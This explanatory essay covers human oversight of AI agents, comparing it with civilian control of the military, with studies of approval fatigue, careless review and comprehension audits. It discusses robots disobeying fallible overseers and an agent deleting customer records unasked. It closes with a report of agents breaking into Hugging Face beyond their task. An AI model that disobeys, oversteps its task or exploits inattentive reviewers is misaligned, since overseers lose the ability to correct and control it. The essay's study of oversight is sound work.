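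## Overruling the agent

An overseer who has questioned the agent, consulted outsiders and read the red team's report may still disagree with what the agent wants to do. The overseer might overrule it because they have the right to decide, or because they are more likely to be correct. An overseer can have the right to decide without being more likely to be correct.

### The right to be wrong

In the article reprinted by the National Defense University, Feaver and Kohn base civilian authority entirely on the right to decide. Voters elect politicians and can remove them, but they don't elect generals. Civilians oversee national security "not because they are right", they write, but because the Constitution and the laws give them the authority and the responsibility. Feaver and Kohn say officers should present options the president won't like, then carry out the president's decision even if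 they think it's mistaken.

The obvious objection is that an elected leader's right to order an attack doesn't make a foolish attack any less deadly. Feaver and Kohn accept that civilians need military advice. If a civilian wants to keep an aircraft carrier off a coast indefinitely, for example, the president should first hear how that would affect later naval operations.

It is harder than it looks for an overseer to justify overruling an agent by being more likely to be correct. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the agent is right with probability *a* and the overseer with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the overseer is

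$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}$$

When an overseer and an agent disagree on a yes-or-no question, the overseer is more likely to be right only if they are more accurate than the agent overall. If the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, the overseer 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, the overseer is right in only about 14 per cent of their disagreements, so an overseer who is usually right would usually be wrong to overrule the agent.

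The overseer may still be more accurate than the agent on a particular subject, such as how many casualties the public will accept. Unequal stakes can also justify a veto. A 14 per cent chance that the agent is wrong is enough reason to stop an act if failure would do more than six times as much harm as success would do good.

### How Johnson chose bombing targets

In March 1965 the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign against North Vietnam that lasted until the autumn of 1968. Critics of close civilian control often cite it as proof that politicians should leave military operations to soldiers.

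The Joint Chiefs had proposed destroying 94 fixed targets, chosen mainly to stop supplies from reaching the war in the South. Parks (1982) recounts in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* that McNamara's legal counsel approved the list, but McNamara and President Johnson rejected it in favour of a gradual campaign. By June 1965 American aircraft had struck only 24 of the 94 targets, according to a 2015 article by John Correll in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

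Johnson and his advisers chose targets after lunch at the White House on Tuesdays. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, lists the regular participants as McNamara, the secretary of state, the national security adviser and the press secretary. No military officer attended regularly until October 1967, more than two and a half years into the campaign. At first the White House approved targets one week at a time. It also drew circles of 30 miles around Hanoi, the capital, and 10 miles around Haiphong, the main port. Commanders needed specific approval for any target inside these circles, and were less likely to get it near the centre. The White House also protected a strip along the Chinese border.

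Officers complained about the delays and the level of detail. General Joseph Moore, who commanded the Air Force's operations from Saigon, said that at first his superiors had to set the bomb load, the number of aircraft and the time they would reach the target before he could send a single aircraft north. If bad weather made the aircraft late, he had to cancel the strike and start again, according to *Rolling Thunder* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

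Parks argues that the gradual approach gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies, import some 2,000 generators and build strong air defences. The weekly target lists also made American flight routes easier to predict, so the North Vietnamese could place missiles along them.

The restrictions also became stricter as they passed down the chain of command. The White House told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, but subordinate commanders feared the consequences of an incident and turned this into a complete ban. An overseer who counts only the acts they personally stopped may therefore underestimate how much sound work their vetoes prevented.

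Johnson was cautious because he had what Clodfelter calls "negative objectives", aims he could achieve only by limiting force. He wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war, protect support for his social programmes at home and avoid making the United States look like a bully. His fear of China was reasonable. In a passage from *Supreme Command* quoted by the Niskanen Center, Cohen notes that China sent more than 300,000 troops to Vietnam, over a thousand of whom died in action. Chinese forces had also fought the Americans in Korea less than fifteen years earlier.

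Cohen points out that Johnson eventually approved most of the targets the Joint Chiefs submitted, but accepts that the slow approvals and the areas placed off limits made the bombing much less effective. He thinks the more serious failure was that Johnson and McNamara controlled such details without testing the military's strategy. They didn't make their officers argue with professionals who disagreed, or ask whether the military commands were suitably organised.

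Johnson could have learned a great deal by asking how the bombing of North Vietnam was organised. The Air Force and the Navy had divided the country into separate bombing zones, and Clodfelter writes that they competed to fly the most missions. During a bomb shortage in 1966, they sent out partly loaded aircraft to keep their mission counts up. One Navy pilot had orders to attack a major bridge with only his cannon. Johnson didn't need to understand air tactics to ask why. But he said he spent ten hours a day worrying about the campaign and "picking the targets one by one", which left less time for such questions.

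Clodfelter estimates that the enemy in the South needed about 34 tons of outside supplies a day in August 1967, which seven trucks could carry and which was less than 1 per cent of what North Vietnam imported. The enemy needed so little because it fought, on average, only one day a month. If these figures are right, no list of targets could have cut off the supplies, and Johnson's vetoes can't explain most of the campaign's failure. Heavy bombing didn't bring victory in South Vietnam either, though commanders faced few political restrictions there.

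Supporters of the military's view often point to 1972, when President Richard Nixon bombed North Vietnam with far fewer restrictions during its invasion of the South. That campaign was more effective, but the invading army used tanks and heavy artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, so he had less reason to hold back. Because the enemy's methods and the diplomatic risks had both changed, the comparison can't show how much difference loosening the restrictions made.

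The experts also did not agree on an alternative. General Harold Johnson, the head of the Army, believed that ground troops would decide the war in the South, while the head of the Air Force wanted heavier bombing. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the Joint Chiefs said they knew of no alternative that could achieve the president's political objectives. Rolling Thunder is therefore a strong argument for having an officer present when politicians set operational details, but it does little to show that politicians should never overrule soldiers.

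### What happens when people correct AI systems

A president can't fight the same war twice to see whether his vetoes helped, but researchers can do something close to this with AI by comparing how well people, an AI system and the two together perform the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

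Combining people with an AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent.

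The formula for disagreements predicts roughly this result. People who know birds well can often tell when the AI has made a mistake, but people who can barely recognise a fake review will often replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one.

The comparison sets a high standard because it uses either the person or the AI, whichever does better on each task, and someone choosing which to rely on may not know that beforehand. People working with AI did better on average than people working alone. Most of the experiments also tested AI systems far weaker than today's.

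*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a later study, disputes how far the pessimistic result applies. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations did relatively better when people found out after each decision whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI tended to help when people also received this feedback, but were associated with worse results when they didn't. These findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of them. But they fit the study of coding agents by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people fixed more hidden faults after seeing how their earlier programs had performed.

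Overruling seems to work best where supervision is already easiest. Someone who reviews hundreds of short programs can learn which of their objections were right, but a president who vetoes bombing raids can seldom learn whether a veto was right.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that to improve on an AI system's results, overseers must intervene when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. This requires both the understanding to notice a problem and the power to correct it. The paper warns that overseers can introduce errors of their own, and that a badly designed system can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

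### The price of an obedient agent

If an overseer's orders are often mistaken, it might be better for an AI agent to disobey some of them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculated what an obedient robot gives up. In their model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes orders an action that doesn't serve it. The robot wants the same outcome as she does, but has to work out her preferences from her orders. If an action *a* is worth *Q*(*a*) to her, the probability that she orders it is proportional to

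$$e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

When *β* is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action. As *β* grows, her orders become closer to random.

If *β* is 2 and she chooses between actions worth 2 and 0, she orders the better one about 73 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot produces an average value of 1.46. A robot that has already learned her preferences can ignore her mistakes and produce 2 every time, which is 0.54 more per decision on average.

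Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has an accurate model and makes the best use of its overseer's orders as evidence of what she wants, it never does worse on average than an obedient robot, and it does better whenever she is fallible. After enough orders, it obeys her only when her order is the best option. If she makes more mistakes, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it takes longer to learn what she wants.

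The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything she cares about. Suppose the action that appears worth 2 also has a side effect worth −4 to her, which the robot's model leaves out. The action is then worth −2, and she orders the harmless alternative about 73 per cent of the time. The robot mistakes her sensible order for an error and always takes the harmful action, so it gets −2, while an obedient robot averages −0.54. Disobeying now loses 1.46, nearly three times as much as it gained in the first example.

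In simulations, robots whose models left out some of the person's concerns disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots that also considered things the person didn't care about were more obedient than necessary, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. It is therefore safer for an agent to consider too many possible concerns than too few.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether it can find preferences that would make each one sensible. If it often can't find any, it keeps obeying. This improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

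Johnson's negative objectives, such as avoiding war with China, were the kind of concern an agent might fail to consider. An officer who judged Johnson's vetoes only by their effect on enemy supplies would have thought many of them senseless, even where they made such a war less likely. An agent that explains its objection and then obeys gives the overseer a chance to correct the mistake, whether it is the agent's or the overseer's own.

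The model assumes that the robot has no goal gap. A robot with one may disobey because it wants something else, and the overseer may not be able to tell this from a sincere attempt to help. Feaver's officers could likewise defend shirking as better judgement. The model also assumes that the person's mistakes are random. An overseer who misunderstands a technical subject may make the same mistake every time, and the agent could take it for a preference. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

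### Aims, risks and technique

These results suggest that the overseer should overrule the agent on aims, acceptable risks and irreversible acts, but defer to it on technique. Overseers usually know their own aims better than the agent does, so they are more likely to be right when the two disagree about them. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, which belongs to whoever answers for the result. Allowing a harmful irreversible act can do so much more harm than blocking a sound one that even a doubtful objection is worth heeding.

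By this rule, Johnson was entitled to keep bombers away from the Chinese border but should have let General Moore decide how many bombs each aircraft carried. Where to attack the supply routes also looks like a technical question. McNamara argued that it made no physical difference whether bombing destroyed a rifle on its way into North Vietnam or farther south. Parks recounts that Harold Brown, the secretary of the Air Force, compared the flow of supplies to the spread of heat and replied that blocking it close to the source has a greater effect. If attacks in the north stopped, more supplies would flow south than extra attacks in the south could destroy. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to attack the whole route, so under the rule McNamara should have deferred.

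But the most valuable northern targets were close to Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border, so following the better technique meant accepting more of the risk Johnson wanted to avoid. Feaver and Kohn say the line between civilian and military matters is not fixed, and that civilians decide where it lies at any given time.

The missile sites around Hanoi show how completely military and political questions can overlap. American forces first detected surface-to-air missile sites in North Vietnam in April 1965. The Joint Chiefs asked to attack them, as any air commander would want to do before the missiles could fire. But the Soviet Union had supplied the missiles and sent specialists to help operate them, so an attack might kill Soviet personnel and widen the war. The White House didn't immediately allow it. On 24 July a missile shot down an American aircraft, and Johnson then authorised attacks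 on sites in the southern part of the country that were firing. By the end of the year there were more than sixty sites around Hanoi and Haiphong.

Destroying the sites early was good military technique, but whether to risk killing Soviet personnel was a political judgement. An overseer who deferred on technique would have accepted that risk without examining it, and one who considered only that risk would have ignored the danger to American pilots. The decision required both the officers' estimate of how many aircraft would be lost by waiting and Johnson's judgement of how large a risk of a wider war he would accept to save them.

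He could also have chosen restrictions that interfered less with the pilots' work. The White House later required photographs showing that a site was occupied before pilots could attack it. Parks writes that this was impractical because the North Vietnamese kept moving their missiles. A rule that let pilots attack any site preparing to fire at them would still have limited the political risk, without making pilots wait for photographs.

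Even the number of aircraft in a raid could have a political purpose, because Johnson meant the bombing to send signals to North Vietnam's leaders. But Parks thinks that North Vietnam took the gradual escalation as a sign of weak will. An overseer who takes over a technical decision because it serves a political aim should therefore have to explain how it does so, and listen to evidence that it doesn't.

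AI agents can create the same difficulty in ordinary work. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to reduce the amount of data it stores, and the agent deletes old customer records. Choosing what to delete is more than a matter of technique, because the company may need those records if a customer disputes a bill from three years ago. The company can let the agent choose most of its methods but require it to ask before it deletes anything permanently.

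### Overriding at the last minute

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, disputes the common view that a human should approve every lethal decision a military AI system makes. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that last-minute overrides are the least reliable way to correct a system's errors in combat, because people have little time, incomplete information and no chance to undo a mistake. The essay does not represent West Point's position.

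Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or a family, and have to rely on clues such as its movements, its timing and how close it is to known dangers. He argues that if such clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into the system. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone.

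He thinks commanders should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. They can debate this for weeks before a war, while a soldier watching a van may have only seconds. The threshold formula from the bin Laden raid shows how they could set the balance. If they consider destroying an innocent van nine times as bad as letting a hostile one pass, the system should fire only when the probability that the van is hostile is above 90 per cent. Choosing that ratio is a judgement about acceptable risk, so it belongs to the overseer under the division of labour above.

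Santoro would still have people watch the system during combat for signs that it was failing generally, such as an unusual pattern of targets, and step in if they found any. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they review many outputs together and may redesign or retrain the system. American policy leaves room for this approach. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot.

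The argument is strongest when the operator has no information that the system lacks, which is the case Santoro has in mind. But a soldier who recognises the driver of the van does have such information, and a veto could prevent a death. Santoro also argues that if a situation is too new for a system trained on large amounts of data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. But that person may at least notice that the situation is strange and hold fire, while a system can produce a confident output for a situation unlike any in its training data.

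Relying on good design also risks repeated errors. If one soldier misjudges a van, the next may judge correctly, but a fault in the system can repeat the same error wherever the military uses it. People who watch for unusual patterns may recognise the problem only after several wrongful strikes. A last-minute veto might prevent the first strike, if the operator has time to look and is free to refuse.

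## Noticing when supervision has become a formality

An operator who has time to review the agent's proposals and is free to refuse them may still approve them all. Supervision is then a formality, because the results would be much the same without any review. People higher up may not notice, since careful and careless reviewers both leave a record of approvals.

### Signs that reviewers have stopped looking

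An overseer can measure several signs of careless review, though each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers spend seconds on each decision | The decisions are trivial | Whether they take longer over complicated or dangerous acts |
| Reviewers reject almost nothing | The agent is nearly always right | How many planted faults they reject |
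| Reviewers can't explain what they approved | A colleague understands it | Whether anyone responsible can explain it without help |
| Output grows faster than review | Automatic checks now do some of the work | How many faults come to light after approval |

The rejection rate is especially easy to misread. If 1 per cent of an agent's acts are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects 1 per cent of all its acts. A reviewer who rejects the same share at random lets through, on average, 99 per cent of the bad acts.

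Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever their managers measure. A reviewer who knows someone is timing each decision can leave the page open and do something else.

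Output has been growing faster than review in open-source AI software. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review each other's changes. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent, so an overseer looking only at that figure would have seen nothing wrong.

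But reviewers' comments per line of code fell to 46 per cent of their earlier level for those changes, and to 36 per cent for changes made with AI. Multiplying these figures by the growth in code suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code. This is only a rough estimate, because the figures cover slightly different sets of changes. Reviewers may have had less to say because automatic tools had already caught the obvious faults, but the pattern also looks like what would happen if they had a fixed amount of attention.

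### Twenty-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man.

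According to the sources, as summarised by Fortune (2024), the list at one point held as many as 37,000 people, and the army knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. One analyst could approve 37,000 names in about five working weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need about 20 working years at an hour each.

Checking that the target was a man could also do little about the errors that mattered. Suppose a tenth of the names were wrong, half of those belonged to women, and every real militant was a man. The check would still leave about 5 per cent of the approved names wrong. Women were likely to account for less than half of the mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

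The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law, The Conversation reports. Fortune reports that Abraham's sources were all unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the sources' accounts at least partly compatible. In both, a machine gathers the data and a person then decides, but the accounts differ over how much that person does. The military described what its rules required, while the sources described what they did, and tired officers can ignore a strict rule. The sources may also have been unrepresentative. Records could settle much of the dispute if they showed when each analyst opened and approved a file, whether they looked at the raw intelligence, and how many names they rejected.

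### The school in Minab

The American strikes on Iran in 2026 are a case with more public evidence. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence, ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

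Members of Congress asked whether AI had picked the school and whether a person had verified the target. By late March the Pentagon had not given an official explanation. Sources briefed on its preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two for about a decade, and the school had its own website.

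Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officers who think the compound was on a target list that American analysts had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again in the last day or two before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the listing unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones.

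If this account is right, a slower review might have failed too. A reviewer who compares a target with the file it came from will nearly always find a match. The colour-blind checker caught bluffers because she had information they lacked, and the Minab reviewers needed something similar, such as a recent photograph or an internet search. A supervisor could have asked them for the date of the newest evidence about who was using the building.

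The pace of the campaign is still concerning. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which makes Maven, compared it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that planning about 1,000 targets then took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. By his figures, and assuming a 40-hour week, the time spent per target fell from more than a week of one person's work to about two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and others may have checked the targets afterwards.

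A month into the Iran war, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials as saying that the software had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a September hearing in Washington, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). None of this establishes how long anyone spent on a typical target.

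### How supervision wears down the supervisor

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues, in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over. The system handles the routine cases that gave operators practice and leaves them the rare and difficult ones. The knowledge gap can therefore grow both because the agent improves and because the overseer gets worse.

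Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper argues from other people's evidence, some of which is only loosely related to supervision. For example, they cite an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Better evidence on skill comes from randomised experiments by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Bodkin and colleagues quote their conclusion that using AI "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", with no significant gain in speed on average. Overseers of coding agents need these abilities. But the experiments studied people learning a new skill, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have. The result is most worrying for organisations that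 expect their beginners to become reviewers later.

Experienced programmers report losing touch with the work in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. One described their understanding of code they hadn't written as "very surface level" and had spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. Some assumed that the agent had followed its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed the tests. The hidden faults in *Looks Fine to Me* relied on the second assumption.

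One programmer in the interviews, however, read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know how the code behaved. People can apparently resist the decline when someone will ask them questions later. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews can't show how common either habit is.

Careless approval may also affect the agent. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems, so a system could learn to produce confident summaries that tired people accept quickly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but don't claim to have observed it.

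They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan. A reviewer who approves a subtly harmful act may never find out about the harm, and so can't learn from the mistake.

### Approval fatigue

The clearest measurements of careless approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask for permission before each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented. Part of the difference is reasonable, because a plan is easier to compare with what the user wants, while a single command may be both harmless and hard to read.

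To find out whether people were reading permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who clicked without reading may also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would make the later group more careless from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic had an interest in people doing badly, because it published the results while announcing that an automatic check would replace manual approval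 by default.

Even if real users are several times more careful, the result is serious. In the first break-even example, 10 per cent of acts were bad and each did 50 units of harm. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of them prevents 0.68 units of harm per act, less than the 1 unit each review uses, so review would be a waste even if the reviewer never stopped a good act.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

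People change how they supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

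Anthropic thinks experienced users change how they supervise rather than supervising less. They stop approving each step, watch the work as a whole and intervene when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible use of limited attention, especially in software, where people can test the result before releasing it.

The Decoder was less enthusiastic about the same figures, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. New users who approve each action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action before it happens. Once they switch approvals off, they can intervene only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise without anyone paying more attention.

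Some invented numbers fit Anthropic's figures exactly. Suppose that all users, however experienced, interrupt 21 per cent of turns when approvals are off and 1 per cent when they are on. If approvals are off in 20 per cent of turns, the overall rate is

$$0.2 \times 21 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$$

per cent. If approvals are off in 40 per cent of turns, it is 9 per cent. The overall rate rises by four percentage points although nobody has become any better at noticing trouble.

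The reasons for interrupting don't settle the matter either. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more intervention.

To tell whether experienced users are directing their attention better or becoming complacent, researchers would need to know what share of harmful acts users stop, and how that share changes with experience on tasks of similar difficulty. If experienced users are directing their attention better, they should stop at least as large a share as beginners, and people should find no more faults in their work afterwards. Complacency would let more faults through, even if users interrupted the agent more often. The cleanest test would randomly assign experienced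 users to approve each step or to monitor the whole task, then plant harmless copies of dangerous commands in both groups' tasks.

### Asking for fewer decisions

If people stop reading after dozens of requests, the obvious remedy is to ask them less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest saving approvals for acts that need human judgement, and grouping related acts so that a reviewer can see their combined effect. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, and regularly do some of the work without AI. People who benefit from an approval should not give it. Research on older kinds of automation supports most of these ideas, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work for agents.

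Better displays may help less than expected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 people working with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could read a full account of the agent's actions but still ended up with the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. One person ordering a pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

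The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. The increase in misplaced confidence is a good reason to test a new display on planted errors before relying on it.

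If an organisation can't slow the agent down or find more reviewers, it would do better to record the work as unreviewed than to keep collecting approvals. Other people may take fewer precautions when they think someone has checked the work.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would directly test whether people understand the AI work they have accepted. Independent expert auditors would spend months inside an AI company. They would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, at random or because of a warning sign like a sudden drop in review. They would study it before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody had time to cram.

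The meeting would resemble a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The team could use software to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Auditors would ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it could fail. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to answer adequately and have understood that aspect when the team accepted the work. The depth required depends on the subject.

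| Understanding required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the software behaves, and the decisions made along the way |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models and the root causes of their behaviour |

The last row is there because nobody can yet fully explain why large AI models behave as they do. The team would not need to know more about this than the rest of the industry does.

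A team could pass, pass on the condition that it fill a gap by a deadline, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team showed that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The team could appeal, but the pause would stay in force during the appeal. Managers could not punish individuals for a poor answer, so individuals should have less reason to bluff.

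A company would not need many audits to detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of its projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

This is only a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues say that the grading rules need refining through experience, and the pilot they want would not impose binding pauses. An audit can show that reviewers lack the understanding they need, but someone who can explain a program may still miss a fault hidden in it, so a pass doesn't show that the work is safe.

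An agent much more capable than anyone on the team might produce a sound design that nobody can explain, and the audit would block it. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people long before its difficulty does. If they are right, an audit would at first mostly require people to spend time on work they can understand. Later it would limit how far a company could let its agents' knowledge exceed its own.

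### What a random sample can find

A reviewer can also check a small number of acts properly instead of glancing at all of them. A reviewer with 50 hours to cover 10,000 acts has 18 seconds for each one, but could spend ten minutes on each act in a random sample of 300.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the 10,000 acts are faulty. If *p* is the share that are faulty, *r* the share of faults that the reviewer catches and *n* the size of the sample, the chance of noticing at least one is approximately

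$$1-(1-pr)^n$$

The sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing a faulty act, but the reviewer also has to recognise it.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Chance of noticing at least one of 100 faulty acts | Chance of noticing a single disastrous act |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 40% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 14% | 0.15% |

If reviewers catch only 40 per cent of the faulty acts they review, they would need a sample of about 750 to bring the chance of noticing one back to 95 per cent. Finding nothing in 300 acts is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent is doing well, and almost none if the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

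Sampling is a poor way to stop individual faults. The careful reviewer would catch about one of the 100 faults on average, while someone who glanced at all 10,000 acts and caught only 5 per cent of the faults would stop five. Sampling is more useful for checking routine review, because a careful second look at 300 approved acts can reveal faults that the first reviewer missed at a glance.

The greatest weakness of checking 300 of the 10,000 actions at random is that the sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including a single disastrous one. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean checking 9,500 actions. Identifying the dangerous actions beforehand works better. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions that agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If that share held here, a reviewer could check all 80 irreversible actions and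 still check 220 others at random.

The smaller random sample would have an 89 per cent chance of containing an ordinary fault, down from 95 per cent. But the reviewer would look at every irreversible act, and at a catch rate of 40 per cent would stop 40 per cent of the disastrous ones, up from 1.2 per cent. This works only if someone can recognise irreversible acts before they happen, and Anthropic's figure came from Claude's own classification of the actions.

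## Judging how far the military experience applies to AI agents

Civilians have supervised soldiers under conditions they could take for granted. Generals have human limits, and a minister who distrusts one general can consult another. Civilians usually have time to ask questions before a campaign. Officers care about promotion and disgrace, and civilians know roughly what an officer could do if he disobeyed. A method that relies on one of these conditions will work on AI agents only if the condition still holds or the overseer can find a substitute.

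### Human limits and equal experts

A minister who has never commanded troops still knows a good deal about generals because they are people. They get tired, they can attend only one meeting at a time, and one who can plan an army's supplies can presumably read a map. AI agents' abilities are much less even. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, the American Air Force officer Cody Nichols (2026) notes that in METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a 30-hour robotics task but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Someone who had seen only the robotics result would have no reason to check the easier work.

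People also share a background that fills the gaps in their instructions. An officer told to find fuel for a convoy doesn't need an order not to rob a hospital. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that contracts between people never cover every circumstance, and that law and culture supply the missing terms. AI designers can't foresee every circumstance either, so the paper calls for research on AI that fills such gaps the way people do.

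Today's language models have learned much of this background, but they don't always act on it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it.

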